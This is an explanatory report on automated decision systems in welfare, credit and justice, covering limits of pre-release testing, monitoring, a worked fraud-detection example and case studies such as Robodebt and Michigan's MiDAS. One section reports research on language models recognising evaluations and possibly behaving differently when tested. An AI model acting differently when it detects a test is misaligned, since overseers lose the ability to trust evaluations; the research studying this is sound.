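# Automated decision systems: the limits of testing before release and the monitoring of risks in operation

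## What are automated decision systems, and how are they tested and monitored?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or gives a score or recommendation that an official or employee acts on. Public bodies use such systems to pick out benefit claims for investigation and to advise judges on whom to release before trial. Banks, employers and hospitals use them to grade loan applicants, sort CVs and warn of illness. The software can be simple. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, include everything from a simple regression (a formula that weights a few facts about a person and adds them up) to a large language model. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes any system that assists or replaces human judgment, whatever the technology.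 This covers a program that estimates the probability of fraud in a transaction, but not one that only checks whether an applicant is 18, the age set by regulations, because that check requires no judgment.

These systems make mistakes, and a mistake can leave someone without an income, a job or treatment. The organisations that build and run them have two main ways of dealing with this. They can test a system before it affects anybody. They can also list in advance the ways it might do harm, watch for signs of each while it runs, and keep a response ready. The question throughout is how far anyone can rely on each method to prevent or limit harm. An organisation can use both, but staff and money are limited, and a regulator or manager who relies on either one should know what it can achieve.

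### Deciding and advising

The US company Upstart provides a clear example of a system that makes credit decisions. Its models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, and the company reports that more than 90% of loans go through with no human intervention on its side (Upstart, 2026).

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs an advisory system for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. People who have just claimed the benefit can ask for an advance on their first payment, and a model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent. Some requests are approved automatically, but high-risk ones go to an employee, who reviews the information and approves or declines. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the system, the employee never sees the risk score and does not learn whether the model sent the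 case, because a control group of other requests arrives in the same queue. DWP does this to guard against human bias. One such bias is automation bias, which *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) defines as including both trusting a system too much and ignoring it when it is right.

In hiring, a tool meant to support decisions can easily end up making them. A recruiter who interviews only the twenty applicants whom a tool ranks highest may think of the ranking as advice, but the tool has decided the outcome for the applicant in three-hundredth place, whose CV nobody read. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, collected evidence from more than 30 employers on tools that screen CVs and score suitability. Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, according to *Algorithms in the hiring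 room*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson. The regulator concluded that many were likely relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement, as SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports.

A system can also move from advising to deciding without any change in the software. In a Utah pilot, an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, according to Healthesystems, physicians review every decision afterwards, and reviews then become monthly. The agent therefore advises in the first phase and, in effect, decides in the second. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still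 in its first phase after the results from its first five months came out in May 2026.

The distinction matters for testing because an advising system affects people only through the person it advises. Liu and colleagues separate the prediction, the decision that follows it, and the outcome of that decision. A trial that compares scores with what happened in past cases tests the prediction, but not what an overworked caseworker will do with a score of 0.8.

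### From design to retirement

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) divides a system's life into three phases. The first covers design, data, training and evaluation, the second covers integration, deployment and monitoring, and the third is decommissioning. The standard applies to AI and excludes simpler automation, but the stages fit both.

During design, the builders decide what problem the system will solve, whom it will affect and whether a simpler method would do. They should also ask how the system could hurt people. The organisation that builds or sells the system is the provider, and the one that uses it to make decisions is the deployer; sometimes one organisation is both. A programmer-flagged risk is a specific way of causing harm that the builders write down before release, together with the signal that would reveal it. For example,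 "The system may flag seasonal workers because their income varies, and a high share of their suspensions would then end in full payment" qualifies because someone can count how many of those suspensions end that way, whereas "The system may be unfair" is too vague. The risk register lists each risk with its signal, an alarm threshold (the value of the signal at which someone must act), the name of the person responsible, and the response.

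If the system learns from data, the builders train it next, holding back some past cases to test it on afterwards. This is the best-known kind of pre-release testing, but the term covers every check that the builders or users make before the output affects real decisions. They may also feed the system extreme or faulty inputs, try it out with the staff who will use it, or compare it with the manual process it is to replace. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, ask for several independent datasets with enough hard cases, and for separate results on the hard and easy ones. The final and most realistic check is a shadow run, in which the system works on live cases but its output is only logged, not acted on. The Digital Transformation Agency acknowledges that full test coverage of an AI system may not be achievable, and recommends sampling from the possible combinations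 of inputs.

Release often begins with a pilot, a limited release in which the output affects real decisions for some of the cases. A pilot is part of operation, though people commonly call it a test. The Government of Canada treats a system as in production once its output contributes to decisions about some real clients, even in a pilot. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) likewise starts the post-deployment period when a system goes into "at least partial working operation". This distinction matters because a wrong output in a pilot may leave someone unable to pay rent, whereas one in a shadow run is only logged.

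Post-deployment monitoring is the planned collection and review of data on how a system behaves, and how it affects people, while in use. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds, which range from whether the system still works as intended, through security and legal compliance, to its effects on society. Shen and colleagues point out that a quantity is fairly easy to monitor once someone has chosen it. But every method for detecting anomalies needs a person to specify what would count as one, and such methods may miss unintended consequences. A risk register supplies that specification for the risks it lists. For other risks, the Digital Transformation Agency wants channels through which people can complain or contest an outcome, and a check on whether some groups have stopped using the service.

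Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, argue for monitoring because developers cannot reliably anticipate many of the harms of AI before release. They mostly discuss general-purpose models, but the argument also applies to automated decision systems. If harms are hard to foresee, testing will miss some of them, and so will monitoring, to the extent that it covers only what the programmers foresaw.

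Staff need to know how to respond to an alarm, so the organisation writes and rehearses a mitigation procedure before release. The procedure sets out who may stop or change the system, what replaces it in the meantime, and how the organisation puts things right for the people affected. Returning to an earlier version is ordinary software practice. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends a mechanism for returning to the last stable version, which is automatic for critical failures that the agency has defined beforehand and controlled by people for all others. Restoring an earlier version does not repay money that the later version withheld, so the organisation has to put that right separately. The Government of Canada advises departments to test their mitigation measures along with the system itself, so some of the preparation for failure also belongs in pre-release testing.

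Testing can stop a harm before anyone suffers it. Monitoring can occasionally do the same, for instance when the incoming cases visibly change before errors increase. More often, some people are harmed before there is anything to measure, and monitoring and a prepared response can then limit how many are harmed and repair the damage.

At the end of a system's life, the deployer shuts it down, tells the people who depend on it and keeps the records, because audits and inquiries may still examine decisions it made years earlier. Before then, what the deployer learns from using the system usually leads to changes in the data, the model or the rules, and the changed system needs testing again.

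### An invented benefits agency

The following sections use the example of an invented benefits agency. It handles 2,000 claims a week, or 104,000 a year, and 2% of them are fraudulent. Its system flags 5% of claims as suspect, and a flag suspends payment. Before release, the agency tested the system on 5,000 past claims. The system flagged 250 of them, of which 60 were fraudulent and 190 honest. If the usual 2% of the 5,000 were fraudulent, the system missed 40 of the 100 fraudulent claims.

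| | Test on past claims | One week of live use | One year of live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5,000 | 2,000 | 104,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 40 | 2,080 |
| Honest claims | 4,900 | 1,960 | 101,920 |
| Flags | 250 | 100 | 5,200 |
| Fraudulent claims with a flag | 60 | 24 | 1,248 |
| Honest claims with a flag | 190 | 76 | 3,952 |
| Fraudulent claims without a flag | 40 | 16 | 832 |

The live columns assume that the system performs in use exactly as it did in the test.

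An honest claim that the system flags is a false positive, called a wrongful flag in this example, and there are 76 a week. A fraudulent claim that gets through is a false negative, and there are 16 a week. A wrongful flag leaves an honest claimant without money, while a missed fraud costs the agency money, so whether the system is any good depends on how one weighs the two errors. The system does much better than chance, finding 60 frauds in the 250 test claims it flagged, when 250 claims picked at random would contain about 5. Yet roughly three flags in four are wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the system classified 4,770 of the 5,000 test claims correctly, or 95.4%, while a system that never flagged anything would have scored 98%.

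So many flags are wrong because of the base rate, the share of cases that are what the system is meant to detect. The system flags only 3.9% of honest claims (190 of 4,900), but honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so these wrongful flags outnumber the 60 frauds it catches (60% of all frauds). A test with a different base rate can hide this problem. If the agency had tested the system on 2,500 fraudulent and 2,500 honest claims, the same two rates would have produced 1,500 correct flags and about 97 wrongful ones, and 94% of flags would have been correct, against 24% in real use. Shen and colleagues therefore ask developers to report results at the real proportions, separately for each class, or in a form that does not depend on the base rate.

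To count errors, the agency needs an outcome label for each claim, which is the truth about the claim as later established. It had the labels for past claims before the test began, but a live claim gets its label only when an investigator has finished. The time between the decision and the label is called the label delay. If investigators look only at flagged claims, the others never get labels (a problem called selective labels), and the 16 missed frauds a week don't appear in any statistics. Labels can also be wrong, since an investigator may mistake a muddled claim for a fraudulent one. This example assumes that the labels in the test are correct.

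Sometimes the label records a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. If the agency's database had recorded overpayments but not fraud, and the agency had trained its system to predict overpayments as a proxy for fraud, people who misread a form would get the same label as people who lied on it. Shen and colleagues give an example from health care, where some algorithms predict the cost of a patient's care to estimate how ill the patient is. Minority groups with poorer access to care spend less, so they look healthier than they are.

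Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and the cases it handles in use. It can make the assumption behind the live columns of the table false. For example, a large local employer might move its staff to variable hours, so that honest claims begin to show the irregular earnings that the system associates with fraud. If the share of honest claims flagged rises from the 3.9% found in testing (190 in 4,900) to 6%, the agency suspends about 118 honest claimants a week instead of 76, but the test result on file does not change.

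## Why do some harms appear only in operation?

The benefits agency counted its system's errors on 5,000 past claims, but the people it may harm are future claimants. Let X be what the agency knows about a claim, Y the truth about it, f(X) the system's output and ℓ the harm an error does. The test estimates the average harm, E(ℓ(f(X), Y)), over the distribution of cases that supplied the test claims. The average harm to future claimants depends on a different distribution, that of the cases the system meets in use. A larger test makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the difference between the two distributions.

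Eight mechanisms can make what happens in use differ from the test result. Some cause the system to be tested against the wrong Y or on an unrepresentative set of cases, and some change the cases after release. Others lie outside the formula, because f(X) is only the system's output, and the harm also depends on the officials, payment software and office capacity around it.

### Proxies

Builders work with existing records, which organisations mostly keep for their own administration. If those records hold only a proxy for what the system should predict, builders usually train and test the system on that same proxy, so the test cannot reveal the mismatch. This happened with health care algorithms that used costs in place of needs. Liu and colleagues recount that one such algorithm appeared equally well calibrated across racial groups in an initial evaluation that also used costs. Researchers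 found the disparity only when they compared the scores with more direct measures of health.

Suppose the benefits agency had used overpayments as its proxy for fraud, and had overpaid 100 of the 190 honest claimants whom the system flagged in the test. The agency would have counted 160 of the 250 flags (64%) as correct, although only 60 (24%) identified fraud. Once the system was in use, the agency would have suspended payments to people who had made an honest mistake, after counting such cases as successes in the test.

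Past decisions are another convenient proxy. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated business tasks for AI agents, includes one in which the agent must find couriers who steal orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra counted a courier as a thief if the company's risk engine had earlier deactivated the account or staff had confirmed a theft. Its models reached an AUC of 0.932 against those labels on later cases. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This figure measures agreement with the company's earlier decisions, which were reliable in only one direction. The task's instructions had recommended these labels, and Astra's note described them as proxies.

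### Selective labels

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a small-loans company that he advised as a graduate student. The company wanted to know whether an AI system could improve on its loan officers. Its records showed whether borrowers had repaid loans that an officer approved and the system would have refused, but there were no repayment records for loans that an officer refused and the system would have approved, because those loans were never made.

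Let Z = 1 mean that the outcome of a case is on record. The company wants to know E((Y − f(X))²), the average squared error over all applicants. As Liu and colleagues point out, a test on the available data estimates E((Y − f(X))² | Z = 1), the average over only those applicants whose outcomes are on record because of someone's earlier decision. The two agree if the recorded cases are a random sample, but officials do not choose cases at random. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such data estimates how likely an outcome is among people for whom an official already expected it, not among people in general.

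In the running example so far, the benefits agency knew the truth about all 5,000 test claims. Suppose instead that officials had investigated only the 500 claims they found most suspicious, and that the agency knew the truth only about those.

| | Investigated | Not investigated | All test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims with a flag | 45 | 15 | 60 |
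| Honest claims | 450 | 4,450 | 4,900 |
| Honest claims with a flag | 105 | 85 | 190 |

The agency can fill in only the "Investigated" column. From that column, it would conclude that the system catches 90% of frauds (45 of 50), when it really catches 60%, and flags 23% of honest claims (105 of 450), when it really flags 3.9%. Selective labels can therefore make a system look better on one measure and worse on another, and the agency could not tell by how much.

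It could still work out upper and lower limits for the number of correct flags. Nobody had investigated 100 of the 250 claims that the system flagged, so the number of correct flags lies between 45, if all 100 claims were honest, and 145, if all were fraudulent. D'Amour explains similar limits for lending, where the uncertainty grows with the share of applicants whom officers refused but the AI system would accept. A randomised trial in which only some officers get AI advice can narrow the range, because the two groups approve somewhat different people and so reveal different outcomes. Some uncertainty remains even then.

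Random investigation deals with the problem more directly. Insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) simulated this practice and found that a model updated on the results may never learn the true relation between a claim's features and fraud. They also simulated a strategy in which high-scoring claims are the most likely to be investigated but every claim has some chance of being selected. The model then appeared to learn the relation correctly, though the general conditions for this remain a conjecture. The drawback is that investigators spend some of their time on claims that are probably honest.

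### When more data of the same kind does not help

Nickel (2024) proved in *No Free Delivery Service* that, for one class of problems, neither a larger dataset nor a statistical correction for how the data came about makes random checks unnecessary.

A film website's data can be laid out as a large table with a row for every user and a column for every film. Each cell holds that user's opinion of that film, but the website has only a few of these opinions. Nickel assumes that the data are passive, meaning they come from what people happened to watch and rate, so a few users and films account for much of the data and most have very little. The aim is to predict the whole table well, with every cell counting equally. The analyst assumes only that the table has rank at most k, which means roughly that k underlying factors explain everyone's tastes, and treats every table that fits the data and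 this limit as equally likely.

Under these assumptions, a test can be valid only if the known cells are dense enough that every user and every film belongs to a group whose members each have at least k known cells in common with other members. Otherwise, many different tables fit the data perfectly and can differ by any amount in the empty cells. The probability that an estimate of the model's error falls within any fixed distance of the true error is then zero. This is true of any estimate based only on such data, including cross-validation (repeatedly holding back a different part of the data) and methods that reweight the data to correct for selection.

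The share of people for whom a test can be valid also falls quickly as the world becomes more complex. Using figures that match a well-known dataset of book ratings, Nickel calculates that the share is 58.8% of users at rank 10, 11.3% at rank 20 and 0.2% at rank 100. The share differs between groups too. In the MovieLens film ratings, a test of a rank-60 model would be valid for 67% of technicians but only 14% of homemakers. Collecting more data in the same way helps very slowly, because most new entries concern the users and films that already have plenty.

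Even under the theorem, a test remains valid for cases like those in the data, within the densely connected part of the table, and wherever someone controls which cases enter the sample. The theorem shows only that the data are not enough to judge whether a model is good, not that any particular model is bad. This result depends heavily on treating all the possible tables as equally likely. An analyst with good reason to favour some of them could conclude more, although the same test could not confirm that reason. The benefits agency is not filling in such a table, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The agency can also investigate a random sample of claims, whereas a film website cannot easily collect its users' opinions on a random sample of films.

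### Distribution shift

Even a test with perfect labels only shows how a system performs on cases from a particular period. That period can become a poor guide if a local employer switches to variable hours, or if a new law lets claimants keep small casual earnings that used to suggest undeclared work. A change in a data feed can cause errors overnight. If the tax office starts to send weekly earnings and the system reads them as monthly, a steady wage appears to have collapsed.

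Some shifts are easier to allow for than others. If the only change is that there are more seasonal workers, the agency can recalculate the total from the error rates it measured for them in testing. But if the law changes what seasonal earnings indicate, those rates no longer apply.

Liu and colleagues describe a case from criminal justice in which the change was an improvement. Courts introduced services and bail reforms that made people awaiting trial less likely to be arrested again. Models trained on data from before these changes can keep overestimating that risk, and critics have called the results "zombie predictions". Combining data from before and after a reform does not fix this, because the model then learns an average of the two situations that may not describe either one.

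### Officials and the effect of a decision

In the running example, investigators decide what happens after a flag has suspended payment, and their decisions can cause harm even if the model's error rate stays the same. They may trust the flags too much. If they wrongly confirm fraud in one in ten flagged honest claims, seven or eight people a week lose their benefit and may face a penalty. They may also notice that three flags in four are wrong and start to clear them without reading the files, which lets fraud through. Or they may reinterpret the score, for example by treating a high probability of fraud as a sign that the fraud is large.

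Liu and colleagues collect several studies of how officials use advice from automated systems. In one large pilot, researchers randomly gave some caseworkers a tool that recommended employment programmes, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a 30-month experiment randomly determined whether judges saw a defendant's risk score, and seeing it made a negligible difference to their decisions overall. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail or give a reason for not doing so. White defendants then gained more leniency than Black defendants at the same risk level. A test of the scores alone would have missed that disparity, because it arose from how judges responded to them.

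Liu and colleagues argue from cases like these that deploying a prediction is a policy intervention, and that accuracy on past data cannot show its effect. Each claimant has two possible outcomes, Y(1) if the agency suspends payment and Y(0) if it pays, and only one of them happens. Accuracy compares a score with a recorded outcome, whereas the system's effect is the average outcome under the decisions people make with the system minus the average under the decisions they would make without it. The agency's test data contain no decisions made with the system. They can show that it would flag 190 honest claimants, but not how many of them would fall behind on rent, or whether an ordinary letter would have recovered as much money.

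A system can make accurate predictions without helping people in practice. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that an advising programme that relied on student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out, however, appears to have had little or no effect on them. A US programme for unemployed people used a model to predict who would need benefits longest and sent them to compulsory services. The model was better than other states' models, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

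A good forecast is sometimes enough. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs nothing more, because the umbrella does not affect the weather and its benefit is obvious. Researchers can also sometimes estimate the effect of a decision from past records, but they need similar people who received different decisions, and they have to assume that no unrecorded fact influenced both the decision and the outcome. Once a system decides by a fixed threshold, claims with the same data all get the same treatment, so there is little to compare except cases just above and below the threshold. A randomised trial gives stronger evidence, but it affects real people and so is already part of operation. Even then, staff who know they are in a trial may pay more attention to the system than usual.

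### Claimants who adapt

People change their behaviour once they have some idea of how a system works. Suppose word spreads that irregular earnings lead to suspension. Fraudulent claimants can invent a steady wage, so the number of frauds the system catches might fall from 24 a week to 12. Honest seasonal workers cannot make their pay regular, so there are still 76 wrongful flags a week, and the share of flags that are correct drops from 24% to 14%. Some honest people may stop claiming, and without a claim the agency would have no record of an error.

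None of this can appear in past claims, because the people who made them were not responding to such a system. Not all adaptation is deceptive. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) distinguish loan applicants who change their data without becoming more likely to repay from those who really improve their finances. Officials adapt as well. Liu and colleagues cite child welfare research in which caseworkers altered the inputs to get the result they wanted and so regain some control over the decision.

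### Feedback

The system's decisions can also change the data the agency later uses to judge or retrain it. A claimant whose payment stops because of a wrongful flag may fall behind on rent and have to move. If the next version treats frequent moves as a sign of fraud, it is more likely to wrongly flag that claimant again.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a theory of predictions that influence what they predict. One of their examples is a bank that expects a borrower to default, charges a higher interest rate for that reason and so makes default more likely. Let θ stand for the settings of a model. Standard machine learning assumes a single distribution of cases, whereas here each model produces its own, D(θ). The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the cases that its own use brings about:

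PR(θ) = E(ℓ(Z; θ)), where Z, a case with its outcome, comes from D(θ).

Changing the parameters of a decision system changes both its predictions and the cases it goes on to receive. A test on past data measures average performance on the cases that arose under the previous procedure, which is different from how the new system will perform on the cases that arise once it is in use.

A stable point is a model θₛ that has the lowest average loss of all models on D(θₛ), the distribution that results from using it. Retraining on the new data gives back the same model. An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that a stable model is not necessarily the best one available. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts an outcome with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. If μ and ε are both 0.2,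 people with X = +1 have a 70% chance of the outcome before a model is used. A model that learns this has θ = 0.2 and predicts 70%, but using it raises the true chance to 74%. Retraining moves θ to 0.24, then to 0.248, and eventually to the stable point μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the predicted and true chances are both 75%.

The performative risk is lowest elsewhere, at μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third. The model then predicts 83% when the true chance is 77%, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it pushes people's chances closer to 0 or 100%, which makes their outcomes easier to predict. If the outcome is default on a loan, the model with the lowest error also causes the most defaults among people with X = +1. Neither kind of solution takes account of the harm to those people.

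Retraining does not always reach a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if εβ/γ is less than 1, where ε measures how far the data distribution moves when the model changes, β measures how sharply the loss responds to changes in the data, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum. Roughly, this means people must not react too strongly to small changes in the model. Under further conditions, stable points lie close to the best model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk. An agency whose error rate levels off after several rounds of retraining therefore has evidence that its system is stable, but the system may still perform poorly.

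Selective labels make this worse, because a lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. Valdrighi and colleagues construct a case with two types of applicant, all of whom would repay. Nine in ten belong to the first type, but the lender accepts only the second and retrains its model on the people it accepted. The retrained model then gives the first type the lowest chance of repayment it can. The applicants' behaviour does not change in this example, so the missing labels alone cause the error. To correct it, the researchers keep rejected applicants in the training data and assume the worst about their unknown outcomes, within plausible limits. In simulated lending, this produced results close to those of a lender that could see every outcome.

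### Joined systems and scale

A test of a model normally starts with a clean file of claims. In use, other software has to match each claim to the right person, import earnings, calculate the payment and send it to the bank. If each of these four steps works for 99% of claims and their failures are independent, about 4% of claims go wrong, or 79 of the agency's 2,000 each week. The system can also fail when every component works as its makers intended. For example, an investigator clears a claim, but the payment software needs a separate instruction to restart payments, and the claimant waits for money that everyone believes has been sent. People may also use scores for purposes that the original test did not cover. Liu and colleagues note that employers have used credit scores in hiring, and that risk scores for pre-trial release can influence plea bargaining.

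Rare errors occur regularly when a system handles many claims. A fault that affects one claim in 10,000 may well be missed in a test of 5,000 claims, but it will affect about ten people a year if the system handles 100,000 claims annually. Human officials also make rare mistakes, but different officials tend to make different ones. A single system repeats its mistake on every claim that meets the same conditions, so it can harm a whole group at once.

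A higher volume of cases can also cause harm, even without any new error in the model. Suppose the agency's investigators can clear 80 flags a week. In a pilot on a fifth of claims, they receive 20 a week and clear them promptly. After full release they receive 100, and the backlog grows by 20 a week. Six months later 520 claims are waiting, and an honest claimant with a new flag goes without money for about six and a half weeks. Liu and colleagues report a real case of this kind, in which a digital health programme did well in a pilot but proved ineffective in a larger trial. The organisation had few staff, so help reached each patient more slowly as numbers grew.

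### Language models that recognise a test

Some decision systems use a language model, for instance to read claimants' letters, and such a model may be able to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use, and the models could tell them apart with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best. The benchmark does not measure whether a model acts differently when it detects a test.

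Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to do so. It also cites 2026 work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they state that they are being tested. One outside evaluator has already declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, compare the problem to the software that Volkswagen's engineers designed to detect emissions tests and change how the car ran. A model, however, can adapt to tests without anyone intending it.

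### What a better test could expose

If the agency pays for the necessary checks, better tests can find faults whose causes already exist before release, including most problems with proxies, missing labels and joined systems. Adaptation and feedback are responses to real decisions, so the agency can only make assumptions about them before release. Tests before release can find some, but not all, of the problems caused by shift, officials' behaviour and scale.

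| Mechanism | What a better test could do | What needs real use |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Compare scores with the true outcome in a sample of cases | Little, if the agency can measure the true outcome |
| Selective labels | Investigate a random sample of claims | New kinds of fraud, which require continued random checks |
| Distribution shift | Simulate changes that the agency knows are coming | Changes that nobody foresaw |
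| Officials | Have staff work through realistic cases | Habits that form under a normal workload |
| Claimants who adapt | Ask experts to try to deceive the system | What claimants actually do |
| Feedback | Simulate it under assumed responses | The real responses, over several rounds of retraining |
| Joined systems | Run dummy claims from application to payment | Rare combinations of records |
| Scale | Test the software and the office at full volume | Very rare errors and the effects of long delays |

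A shadow run is a better test than one on past data because it uses current cases and live data feeds, and it gives a language model fewer clues that it is being tested. But nobody acts on its output, so the run cannot show how the output would affect officials, claimants or later data. A pilot can show these effects, but it may end too soon, because claimants need time to learn how the system works, and feedback appears only when their later claims reach the agency.

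## Could better testing have prevented the best-documented failures?

Inquiries, courts, journalists and researchers have studied six automated decision systems closely enough to answer most of five questions about each: what the organisation tested before release, what went wrong, who noticed and how, how long it took, and whether a feasible test would have caught the problem. A feasible test is one the organisation could have run with the data and staff it had at the time. Almost any fault looks easy to test for in hindsight, so it also matters whether anybody had a reason to run that test before release.

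### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits and ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. The benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year or period of employment. The system divided the total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the two differed and the person did not reply or could not explain the difference, the system raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

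Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. The system would average the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights and wrongly calculate that the student had A$500 in unreported earnings for each fortnight on benefits. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, wrote on Austaxpolicy that averaging is particularly unlikely to be accurate for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

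Before Robodebt, the government used tax data only to choose files for review. According to the overview of the Royal Commission's report, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officers checked about 20,000 files a year and contacted the person, and if necessary the employer, before raising a debt. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three earlier years, mostly with no officer involved.

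Officials knew about the central flaw before launch. In November 2014 a policy adviser in the social services department warned colleagues that averaging was inconsistent with the law and that the debts could be wrong, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). A lawyer in the same department gave similar, more cautious advice in December. Meanwhile, the human services department, which was designing the scheme, had compared debts calculated with and without averaging and found that averaging increased them by 13.06%. This was the closest anyone came to testing the method, but it was a weak test because averaging makes some debts too high and others too low, so an overall rise of 13% can hide much larger errors in individual cases. Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the human services department, also had reservations about putting the proposal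 forward without testing it with "policy, legal or external stakeholders", according to Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found, on the balance of probabilities, that a senior human services official had intentionally misled the other department while they were preparing it.

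The human services department then ran a pilot with 1,000 people, and 58% of those who received a letter did not respond, according to The Canberra Times' *Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems*. This should have worried the department, because people who did not respond were given debts based on averaging. In September 2016 it moved from a limited release, whose last stage involved about 1,000 people, to sending 20,000 letters a week. It had not properly evaluated the earlier trials or tested the online screens with recipients. The software sometimes deleted earnings that people had declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with, had debts based on averaging.

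People soon noticed the errors. The Ombudsman's office was already tracking a high number of complaints in October 2016, and in December complaints about benefit debts and data matching almost tripled. By the new year the media were running many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts. Karen Harfield, the official in charge of the roll-out, later testified that in early January 2017 she suggested declaring a major incident and that her superior angrily dismissed the idea. The department paused the system that month and resumed it after the Ombudsman concluded in April that the debts were accurate on the information available and that the system's rules reflected the law. The anti-corruption commission later found that a social services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office before it reached that conclusion.

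Averaging continued until November 2019, almost three years after the problem became public. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

The department could have tested income averaging on a few hundred of the thousands of files that officers had already checked in detail, comparing the averaged debts with debts based on what people had really earned each fortnight. Officers had chosen these files because the discrepancies were large, so the error rate would not have applied to everyone, but the comparison would have revealed false debts. It would probably have revealed many, since almost nobody with earnings had completely stable ones, according to departmental data that Whiteford analysed (ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*). Checking that the software followed its specification would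 not have exposed the central flaw, because the designers intended it to divide income evenly.

It is less clear that this test would have prevented the scheme. People who left legal warnings out of a Cabinet proposal might also have left out a bad test result. A test can stop a release only if the result reaches someone willing and able to act on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended specific testing to ensure that new schemes put recipients first. It also asked the government to consider giving a separate body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

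### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan made a similar mistake a little earlier, when its unemployment insurance agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. According to the claimants' allegations, which a federal appeals court summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), it then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and automatically found fraud if no answer came within ten days. The questionnaires went to online accounts that many people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming. The system also spread earnings evenly over weeks in which a person might not have worked.

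Claimants and their lawyers contested the findings, and some sued in 2015. The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone that year, after almost two years of doing so. It later reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings and reversed 93%. About 40,000 people were falsely accused in total, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

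It is unclear whether the agency compared any of the system's findings with full investigations before release, but even a small comparison would have been enough to reveal the problem. If 93% of findings are wrong, the chance that at least half of a random sample of 20 are right is less than one in a million. An experienced investigator could have checked 20 cases in days or weeks. The agency could have used the same review that it carried out afterwards, without advanced statistics or special data.

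### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits and used a risk model to help choose which applications to check. In 2020, the country's data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, which it judged unlawful and discriminatory. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The affair put families in debt and led the government to resign in 2021. Not every accusation came from the model, because officials also investigated whole childminding agencies and all the parents who used them.

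Parents, a lawyer who represented some of them, the National Ombudsman and journalists exposed the affair. In 2017 the Ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of families, but the scandal became widely known only in 2018 and 2019.

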